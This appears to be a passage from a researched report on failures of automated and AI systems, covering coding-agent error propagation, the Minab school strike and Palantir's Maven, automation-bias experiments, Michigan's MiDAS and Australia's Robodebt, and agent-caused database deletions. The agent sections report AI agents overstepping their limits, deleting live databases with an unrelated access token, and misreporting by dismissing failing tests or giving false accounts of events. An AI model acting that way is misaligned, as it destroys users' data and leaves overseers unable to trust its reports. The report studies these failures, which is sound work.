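None of the four studies used the strongest models of late 2026, and it is unclear whether those would do better. Qwen3.5-397B was much better than older models at spotting Singh and Pawar's false figures, but *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that larger models correct each other less because their more persuasive justifications lead them to defer to one another. In its experiments, large models agreed almost completely and rarely corrected each other, while small ones stayed more independent.

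The closest test on current models involves a single agent that builds on its own earlier work. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten coding agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 73 software features to develop in 2 to 10 stages. Hidden tests checked the code after each stage, but the agents never learned the results. The agents got the next stage's new functions right 70.2 per cent of the time after a stage that passed, and 22.6 per cent after a stage that failed.

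The gap remained when the researchers compared agents on the same stage of the same feature (72.6 against 29.0 per cent). This comparison controls for the difficulty of the feature, which could produce such a gap without any error carrying over, since an agent that struggles with one stage will probably struggle with the next. The researchers also traced 72.9 per cent of failures in later stages at least partly to a defect from an earlier stage.

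In 94.9 per cent of the stages that followed a failure, the agent did not notice the earlier error. The figure was 95.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 95.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, so the strongest models were no better at this than the rest. When agents did notice the error, they fixed it in 34 of 50 cases. The agents had received the earlier specifications in the same session, so access to the original request is not enough if an agent doesn't check its work against that request.

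The agents' own tests gave little protection. Among stages that came after a failed stage and ended with a passing self-test, only 24.5 per cent also passed the hidden test of the new functions. An agent that has misread a requirement can write the same misreading into its test. When a self-test failed at the end of a stage, the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated or as an older problem in 321 of 367 cases. It had checked that explanation against the starting code in only 23 of those 321.

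FeatureArc also offers better evidence about length than the four studies of separate agents. The agents completed 44.4 per cent of two-stage features but only 1.5 per cent of those with five or more stages. But when every earlier stage had passed, their success rate at the next one showed no downward trend. Longer features gave the agents more chances to fail, and one failure tended to make later stages fail too. This explains only part of the decline, because at the average success rates agents would have completed about 15 per cent of five-stage features. The longer features were probably harder as well.

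Opus 5.5 seems to respond to errors far more often in *Omokage* (2026), a study of agents that write code for graphics processors, than in FeatureArc. Two AI systems reviewed the same sessions, and by their counts the model ignored or missed only 1.0 per cent or 1.7 per cent of performance errors, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 ignored most of them. The kind of error may explain the difference from FeatureArc. An agent can discover that a program is slow by timing it, but a program that does the wrong thing may run without any sign of trouble.

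## How an outdated record led to the strike on a school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American forces hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab during classes. They seem to have hit the building they aimed at. It had been a school for about ten years, but a target database still listed it as part of a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The record had once been correct, unlike the chatbot's identification of the cargo in the ship incident.

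Outsiders have to reconstruct the chain of events from satellite images and press reports, many of which rely on unnamed officials. The Pentagon has conducted its own inquiry but had not released it as of 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg story of 15 October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect a release before the elections of 3 November.

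Counts of the dead differ. Minab's prosecutor gives a final figure of 156, which Crust News breaks down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Iranian state media gave 168 in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (PressTV, 2026), and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) put the toll at over 170. *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Gritten, 2026) gives at least 177, but that figure also includes deaths from a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd.

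The prosecutor and the UN mission almost agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence if both relied on the same Iranian records. An Associated Press reconstruction, carried in 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), found in July that there was still no complete list of the dead and that nobody had established how many munitions hit the school.

### A school beside a naval base

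Satellite images from 2013 show the building inside the base's walls. By September 2016, a new wall separated it from the base, according to doc.surf's *2026 Minab school attack*. The school had three entrances of its own, none with a military checkpoint.

Later images made the school building's use clearer. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes one from 1 December 2025, three months before the strike, in which people are visible in front of the school and the grounds and walls seem to have been repainted. It also shows new walls, gates and probable guard positions in the naval compound next door. Anyone who checked only whether the site was still military would have found a busy base and might not have noticed that the record was wrong about one building within it.

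People outside the military could have found the school easily. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that the school appeared in Iranian business listings. The UN mission called the school "clearly identifiable". But this information could have prevented the strike only if somebody had entered it into the system the target planners used.

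### The note outside the target database

At least one American analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool was not connected to the official database from which the military develops targets, and the note never reached commanders.

What the analyst wrote is not entirely clear. According to The Decoder's headline, the analyst noted that the building was a school, but the article mentions only "changes". A planner who read the word "school" would have known at once to take the building off the list, without having to find out what had changed at the site.

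The official database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs it and has been building an automated replacement, MARS, which is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. According to the Los Angeles Times, at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. An analyst could therefore notice the change, but the target list would stay the same unless somebody copied the finding into the official database.

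Staff reviewed the building several times but never updated the database. It is unclear from the accounts whether the reviewers missed the school or saw it and failed to correct the entry. The reviews may even have done harm, because if the system showed that someone had looked at the entry recently, a planner could reasonably have assumed the old description was current.

Old imagery is part of the explanation too, but it cannot be all of it. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, when the wall had been standing for at least two years. Albergotti's sources say the changes were subtle and reviewers would have had little reason for doubt unless they compared newer images with older ones. That may be right, but if the dates are correct, reviewers would have seen the wall by comparing the image they already had with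 the one from 2013.

Entries like this one become less reliable with age, even if they were correct when written. If, for illustration, 2 per cent of listed buildings changed use each year, 13 per cent of uncorrected entries would be wrong after seven years (1 − 0.98⁷) and 33 per cent after 20. The Los Angeles Times found that some US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Planners can allow for an entry's age only if they can see when somebody last confirmed it. Otherwise, they have to treat a "naval facility" label from 2013 the same as one from last month.

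### From the target list to the missile

Former military leaders told Albergotti that the compound would have been a deliberate target, one that planners choose in advance. Central Command keeps a list of such targets, built up over decades. Military lawyers examine the list, and experts said that a target identified as a school would have been removed. But the legal review depended on the same outdated description, and a lawyer who reads that a building belongs to a naval base will assess the legality of striking a naval base.

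Other reviewers would have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they would usually request computer vision analysis, in which software compares satellite images in fine detail to find changes. This order is odd, because reviewers had to notice an anomaly before using software that could have found changes they would overlook. Albergotti's experts did not know whether anyone had requested the analysis for Minab.

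The military also has an optional procedure called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is not known whether it vetted this one. If it did not, making vetting compulsory might have saved the school. If it did, the vetting failed, and requiring more vetting would help only if the vetters consulted something other than the old entry and images.

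The number of targets left less time for each. The military used the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. Albergotti reports that it condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. According to The Decoder, it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and the Wall Street Journal reports that over 3,000 targets were hit in the first days. Even if 99 per cent of the entries behind 1,000 targets were correct, ten would be wrong.

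Checking that many targets would still have been feasible. At 15 minutes each, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one eight-hour day for about 31 people. Albergotti describes thousands of people gathering intelligence and analysing images for target lists, though they may not have had the right skills. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He also said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

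A wall had separated the school from the military site since 2016, so planners had years to check the building without time pressure. The rush of the first day therefore does not fully explain the error.

The Pentagon's 2022 plan for limiting civilian harm called for teams to help commanders understand where civilians lived and worked, the kind of knowledge that was missing at Minab. In 2025 the Pentagon moved to close the offices behind that plan. According to Crust News, a resolution to impeach Hegseth, filed in September 2026, stresses that the strike followed his move to repeal civilian-protection requirements. The sequence makes a connection plausible, but to establish one, investigators would have to show that the missing staff would have examined this target.

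| Step | What was known | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, 2016 onwards | A wall separated the building from the base | Reviewers did not correct the entry |
| Analyst's note, 2019 | The site had changed | The tool had no link to the target database |
| Target database | The building was listed as military | The description was out of date |
| Legal review | The listed target was a naval facility | Lawyers would have relied on the listing |
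| Final review | Unknown | Unclear whether anyone compared images or vetted the target |

### What Maven contributed

Maven did not create the error, since the wall was already up when the project began. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from heise online, dates the project's start to 2017, when its purpose was to analyse reconnaissance and drone images automatically. People dispute whether the software carried the old error forward and whether it made its users less careful.

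Albergotti argued in an article published on 18 March that people were responsible. The article's sources said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on a list. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in more information than human reviewers and could have found the school through a simple search. Heise online also ruled out a language model as the cause but gave the software a larger role, reporting that Maven, or a system like it, processed an outdated entry at high speed without enough human review.

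Later reports suggest that AI played a larger role. Klare wrote in May that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that the unpublished inquiry blamed flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

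Bloomberg's later account deserves more weight on this question because it describes the findings of an inquiry that interviewed people involved in the strike, while Albergotti's sources were partly describing how targeting normally works. Despite their contrasting headlines, both accounts could be true if people let the record go out of date and Maven then recommended the site because of it. "Overreliance on AI" is vague. It could mean that officers approved Maven's recommendations too readily, trusted its summaries of intelligence, or left it to do checks that it did not do.

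If Maven's recommendation came from the same database entry, it would have added little or no evidence about the building. An officer who saw a military listing and a matching recommendation might have counted them as two reasons to strike, just as readers of the Iraq estimate mistook one source for several. The public does not know what the officer could see. A log of what Maven displayed, including the age of the entry and the reason for the recommendation, would do more to settle the dispute than further statements from former officials.

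Some reports conflate the role of language models with Maven's. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's model Claude, built into Maven, suggested the roughly 1,000 targets. Albergotti describes a narrower role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents while Maven suggested targets and ranked options. Neither report shows that Claude produced anything about the school.

It is also unclear whether staff expected Maven to flag stale records. If they did, analysts could have left an old entry unchecked because they assumed the software would flag it, while the software kept using the entry because no analyst had changed it. If they did not, overreliance describes what happened less well, and the fault lies more with the reviews that people carried out themselves.

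David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since commanders choose targets under US doctrine. But a person's approval of the strike would not show how closely they examined the target.

The early record gives little support to the hope that AI will make such strikes rarer overall. Albergotti compares AI with self-driving cars, which can cause horrific accidents and still be safer than human drivers. But *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which studied the first military uses of AI in Somalia, found no evidence that they had reduced civilian harm, which rose after Maven's introduction. Maven did not necessarily cause the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

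### Experiments on automation bias

A recommendation from Maven could have affected the people reviewing it through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Most of the good experiments on automation bias come from medicine, where researchers can compare a decision with a known answer.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign breast scans to standard categories of suspicion. Each scan came with a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

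| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group lost 37 percentage points. Neighbouring categories are easy to confuse, so people may be harder to sway when the right answer is clearer.

Training in AI does not remove the effect either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI six written cases, with ChatGPT's advice on each. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for those who received sound advice. After statistical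 adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large.

The effect of time pressure is less certain. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. AI advice improved their performance overall, but they also abandoned correct estimates in favour of wrong advice at a rate of 7 per cent. They did not do this more often under time pressure, but when they did it, they seemed to move further towards the wrong advice. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in how often this happened.

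People may also be more likely to accept an AI's errors when rejecting them takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while paying for good performance made no consistent difference. A target reviewer with doubts about an entry is in a similar position, because objecting leads to more analysis, whereas the reviewer can approve the entry and move on to the next target.

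*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) is the closest of these experiments to military work. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. But the participants were members of the public, and their answers did not put lives at risk.

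These results make it plausible that a recommendation from Maven would have made officers more likely to approve a wrong target. They do not show that this happened at Minab, and their percentages can't be assumed to hold for military reviewers. The radiologists and pathologists could also see the evidence in the image they were judging, while a reviewer with an old entry and an old image may have had nothing on the screen that contradicted Maven's recommendation. That reviewer would need a reason to look for more evidence, and most of these experiments did not test whether people do so.

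A closer parallel is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer that usually warned them of problems. When the computer failed to warn of a problem, people who had it were more likely to miss the problem than people who monitored the instruments unaided. If the reviewers did expect Maven to flag stale records, the lack of a warning about the school could have reassured them in the same way.

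### Reviews and repairs after the strike

The military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, a US official told the Associated Press, so it could have begun looking for the cause straight away. A command investigation that began in March included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. But CNN reported in July that the standard intelligence review had not taken place. Accounts of CNN's story differ on whether the Pentagon delayed the review or never ordered it. An official quoted by Crust News said that "there was no detailed analysis conducted" and that Central Command had blocked others from looking into the matter.

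The delay matters beyond this case because the same database holds many other entries. An intelligence review could have checked how many were equally old and whether other analysts' notes were stored in unconnected tools. The Defense Intelligence Agency did not directly address Bloomberg's questions about the database's flaws, and a spokesperson referred to the thorough work of its analysts.

Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This would probably have flagged the school, since an internet search could find it, without a reviewer having to notice something odd first. It would also use information from outside the military's records, which repeated reviews of the old entry apparently did not do.

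Such a check would be less useful the more often it raised false alarms. If it flagged 5 per cent of 1,000 targets, reviewers could spend an hour or more on each of the 50. If it flagged half of them, reviewers under pressure would probably start dismissing the warnings. An enemy could also label a barracks as a school on a public map, so a mismatch would justify checking recent images of the building, but would not be enough on its own to remove it from the target list.

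## Automated action with no person in between

Several people could have stopped the strike on the Minab school. In some systems nobody has that chance, because a program both makes the finding and triggers the penalty. Michigan and Australia ran benefit systems like this in the 2010s. Both applied fixed rules to official records and used no language model, so their failures show how much damage such systems can do even without hallucinations.

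### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began deciding unemployment insurance fraud cases in October 2013 and ran for nearly two years without active human oversight. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports, from records obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that a major fault in importing data often left the system without all the information it needed to determine fraud, but it still issued findings.

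Suppose an employer's record says a worker left in March, while the worker's claim says April. The worker may have lied, either side may have typed the wrong month, or a correction may have been lost in the import. Only the lie is fraud, because fraud requires intent to deceive, and two conflicting dates are very weak evidence of intent. A clerk could phone the employer to check. A program that goes straight from the mismatch to a fraud finding omits the most important step, which is establishing whether the worker meant to deceive.

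After the finding, the state told workers that they owed thousands of dollars in repaid benefits, plus interest and large penalties, according to the Michigan League for Public Policy. The notices did not explain the finding, and some workers learned of the accusation only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that a lawyer for the state told a court the system had also searched old claims, going back another six years, so someone could be accused over a claim from 2007.

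MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between October 2013 and August 2015, or about 80 a day. In late 2016 the state, working with the US Department of Labor, reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965 (93 per cent). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives these counts.

The 93 per cent applies only to findings that no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. In May 2017 the agency was reviewing about 28,000 more cases, apparently most of the remainder, and had reversed 47.5 per cent of those it had reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If that rate held for all 31,206 cases outside the first review, about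 two-thirds of the 53,633 findings were wrong.

Even with human involvement, 47.5 per cent of the accusations were false, compared with 93 per cent without it. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the difference may not be due to human involvement alone.

The appeals had given an earlier warning. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found in February 2016 that only 8 per cent of appeals had upheld the fraud finding. Innocent people may be more likely to appeal, which would make the system look worse than it was, but the later review found almost the same error rate, so this effect was probably small.

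### Income averaging in Australia

The Australian government ran a scheme, popularly called Robodebt, from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, the Department of Human Services developed the scheme and applied it to payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's earnings figure covered a longer period, usually a year. The scheme spread that figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

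A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. The year has 26 fortnights, so the tax office records A$26,000. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person truthfully reported earning nothing. If, for illustration, the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the program would calculate an overpayment of A$425 in each of those 13 fortnights, and a total debt of A$5,525, although the person owes nothing.

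Averaging would give the same figure for someone who cheated. If a person earned A$2,000 a fortnight while on benefits, hid it, and earned nothing in the other half of the year, the annual total would again be A$26,000 and the calculated debt A$5,525, which would be too small. The annual total doesn't record when the person earned the money, and by the data processing inequality no later calculation from that total could recover the timing, though payslips could provide it.

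Averaging works only for people whose earnings are steady all year. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the inquiry into the scheme, pointed out in The Conversation that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. Averaging is especially inaccurate for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. People with unsteady work are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year, so the method was least accurate for many of the people it was used on.

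That inquiry was a Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former judge, who reported in July 2023. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023). In her preface, Holmes described averaging without other evidence as "patently unreliable" (reproduced in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023).

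Officials had raised the legal problem before the scheme began. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, recounts that the Department of Social Services told the Department of Human Services throughout January and February 2015 that the law would need to change. On 20 February the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that said the law might need to change. The proposal that later went to cabinet did not disclose that the scheme would use averaging, and the commission found it misleading. Ministers who knew only that proposal could hardly have asked whether averaging was legal. The legal doubt was lost as advice moved up to decision-makers, much as doubts about Iraq's weapons were in 2002.

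By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, but the government continued it for almost three more years. The Federal Court ruled it unlawful in 2019. A settlement of A$1.2 billion followed in 2020, according to The New Daily (2023).

Estimates of Robodebt's scale vary with what is counted. Mortgage Business reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, an average of at most about A$4,300 each. The New Daily says the government wrongfully recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 people. Both can be right, since not everyone with a debt had paid it. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, but it also blames the rival party that had been in government, so the lower figures are safer to use.

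### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Unlike the benefit systems, which could do only what their designers had planned, an AI agent can diagnose a problem, choose a remedy nobody had planned and carry it out in the same session. PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its live database this way on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

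The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match. It concluded that deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, would fix this. To delete the volume, it looked for an access token (a kind of password for programs) and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses. The agent then sent a single command, which deleted the live database and the backups stored with it within nine seconds.

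The agent correctly observed a credential mismatch, but it then wrongly assumed that deleting the volume was a sensible repair and that the volume belonged only to the test copy. The mismatch supported neither assumption, and looking up the volume could have exposed the second, more dangerous one.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This reply fits the record of the command, but it is weak evidence of what caused the behaviour, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

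Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It agrees with Crane about the command but disputes some of the rest. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Both writers have an interest in the matter, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Abdelwahab was writing for Railway, which Crane had criticised. They agree that this token could do far more than its purpose required.

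### A cleanup that deleted the original

Two months earlier, DataTalks.Club lost its course platform over about an hour, with a person involved at almost every step. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, founder Alexey Grigorev describes using Anthropic's Claude Code to set up a second website. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud services and records them in a "state file". Claude advised keeping the two projects separate, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

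Grigorev had also moved to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing platform as if it did not exist and began to build it again. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said he had expected five or six new items and saw about a hundred. The agent was already creating them because he had turned off its requests for permission. He stopped it and told it to delete only the duplicates.

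While the agent did so, he copied the old state file across in an archive. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the new state file with the old one. When some duplicates proved hard to delete, the agent proposed using Terraform's "destroy" command, reasoning that Terraform had created them and could remove them more cleanly. That would have been sound earlier, when the state file listed only the duplicates, but the file now listed the real platform, so the command deleted the platform.

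Grigorev could have stopped the command, but he thought the proposal made sense and let it run. He didn't know that the file had changed, so he didn't realize that the argument, though reasonable, was about the wrong list. Claude Code had access to the live platform, so his review was the only check before the deletion.

### How common these errors are

There have been other cases besides PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze that was supposed to prevent changes, Fortune (2025) reported. A year later, Claude Opus 5 gave a database tool the address of a developer's live database where the address of a disposable one should have gone, and the tool wiped all 22 tables, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). This account relies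 on the developer's Reddit post.

News reports of such failures can be wrong about the cause. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested reported causes in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* by rebuilding 96 incidents offline, most of them with a matched version that lacked only the suspected cause. Five models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions with the suspected cause and at most 1 per cent of sessions without it.

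In a reconstruction of the Replit case, the project's tests used the same database as the live site, so an agent that ran the tests to check its repair wiped the records. This happened in about half of the sessions. When the tests had a temporary database, all 15 sessions left the records intact. Two commercial coding products asked for permission instead and did no damage in three attempts each, so the result depends on the setup as well as the hazard. Neither product repeated the DataTalks.Club deletion, perhaps because a reconstruction leaves out much of the conversation that led up to the original deletion.

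Of the 72 incidents in their collection that caused harm outside tests, 62 involved no attacker. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), which examined 547 failures of coding agents, likewise found that the most consequential ones arose during ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues examined 164 harmful sessions from two models and found that in 64 of them the agent had already read something that revealed the danger. In all 164, the agent acted without first naming the danger in its text.

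### Objecting, undoing and noticing

| Case | Chance to object before the action | How far it was undone | Errors before the action stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Appeals existed, but many notices were inadequate | Refunds from 2017; a settlement in 2024 | At least 20,965 false fraud findings |
| Robodebt | People could send payslips, if they still had them | Averaged debts cut to zero from 2020 | Unlawful debts against over 400,000 people |
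| PocketOS | None | Railway recovered the data | One deletion, after at least two wrong assumptions |
| DataTalks.Club | Grigorev could object; his students couldn't | Amazon restored the data after 24 hours | One deletion, after several mistakes by man and agent |

The right to object did little to help people in the benefit systems because they had to disprove a finding they could not see. Michigan's auditor found that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, which kept people from appealing in time. Robodebt's letters did not explain how the debt had arisen and for some periods gave no telephone number, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government refused to review some debts without payslips or bank statements. Even a person who had made every report honestly might have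 neither for a job in 2011.

To be useful, an objection must also come before the money is taken. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) said it would continue to delay collection while an appeal was pending. That protects people who know they have been accused, but not those who first find out when part of their pay is missing.

PocketOS's customers, the rental firms, had even less opportunity to object, since they had never dealt with the agent or with Railway. They found out on Saturday morning, when people arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of their bookings.

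Money is easier to return than data, but governments took years to return it, too late to help someone who could not pay the rent in 2014. Michigan announced in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). About 3,000 people had to wait for a further $20 million until a court approved it in January 2024 (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024).

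Both companies got their data back, but partly by luck. Grigorev's automatic backups were deleted with the database, and he recovered it only because Amazon had kept a copy that he couldn't see. More than 30 hours after the PocketOS deletion, Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and he was running the business from a three-month-old backup. Railway's website already allowed 48 hours to reverse a deletion, and the company has since added the same delay to the route the agent used, which had none. In the Replit case, the user was wrongly told that the data could not be restored. He then restored it, according to his posts in LatestLY, but if he had believed this second false finding, the damage from the first would have been permanent.

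Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied public reports of agents misusing files. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40 per cent involved a loss that nobody could fully reverse. The share is probably lower for agent errors in general, because people rarely publish reports about files they quickly restored.

The benefit systems made one kind of mistake thousands of times, while the agents made several different mistakes that led to a single disaster, and this difference affects how soon anyone notices. A deleted database takes a website down, and Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. A false debt leaves the system running normally, and each recipient sees one letter, which could be an isolated error. Only the agency can see the total, and if it is trying to catch fraud, it may even see a rising total as success.

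Noticing an error quickly does not always prevent damage. Grigorev spotted the unwanted duplicates almost at once, but the attempt to remove them destroyed the platform.

Agents also make errors that are harder to notice than a missing website. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 per cent and gave a false account of events in another 11 per cent. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but about one in ten found out later, and 8 per cent were still unaware when security researchers reported the problem. The true shares are probably higher, since unnoticed errors don't appear in public reports.

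## Do structured analytic techniques improve analysis?

Michigan's fraud system treated mismatched records as proof of a lie. Analysts make a similar mistake when they settle on one explanation before considering the others. Intelligence agencies guard against this mainly with structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. American analysts could mostly choose whether to use them until Congress made them mandatory in 2004, after the intelligence failures over the 11 September attacks and Iraq.

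The agencies worry most about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and explain away the rest. According to the National Academies, the techniques are also supposed to help analysts work together and to document the reasoning behind a judgment.

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down what their argument takes for granted and examine each item. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes a CIA paper built around such a check. The CIA analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. For each, they set out the evidence for and against it, the gaps in that evidence, and what would follow if the assumption was wrong. They also looked for signs that the assumption had once been true but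 no longer was. Nobody answered the question of whether the target record for the Minab school was still true.

Devil's advocacy means having someone argue against the group's view, whether or not they disagree with it. The evidence on it is mixed. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which it did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes left them more confident in their original view. One possible reason is that a group feels it has dealt with an objection once it has heard it.

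### Three explanations for one cargo

The best-known technique is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), devised by the CIA analyst Richards Heuer. Analysts list the hypotheses, which should cover every possibility without overlapping, and then the evidence. In a matrix, they rate how well each item of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). They remove items that don't help to tell the hypotheses apart, then add up only the negative ratings and rank first the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Finally, they check whether the ranking depends on a few doubtful items and list future events that would support or undermine it.

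The rule ignores positive ratings because evidence often fits several hypotheses, so an analyst can collect a lot of support for a favourite without noticing that it supports the rivals equally well. This resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's point that one black swan disproves "all swans are white", which no number of white swans can prove. But intelligence questions are usually about a particular case, such as what is in a ship's hold, and one item of evidence rarely settles them.

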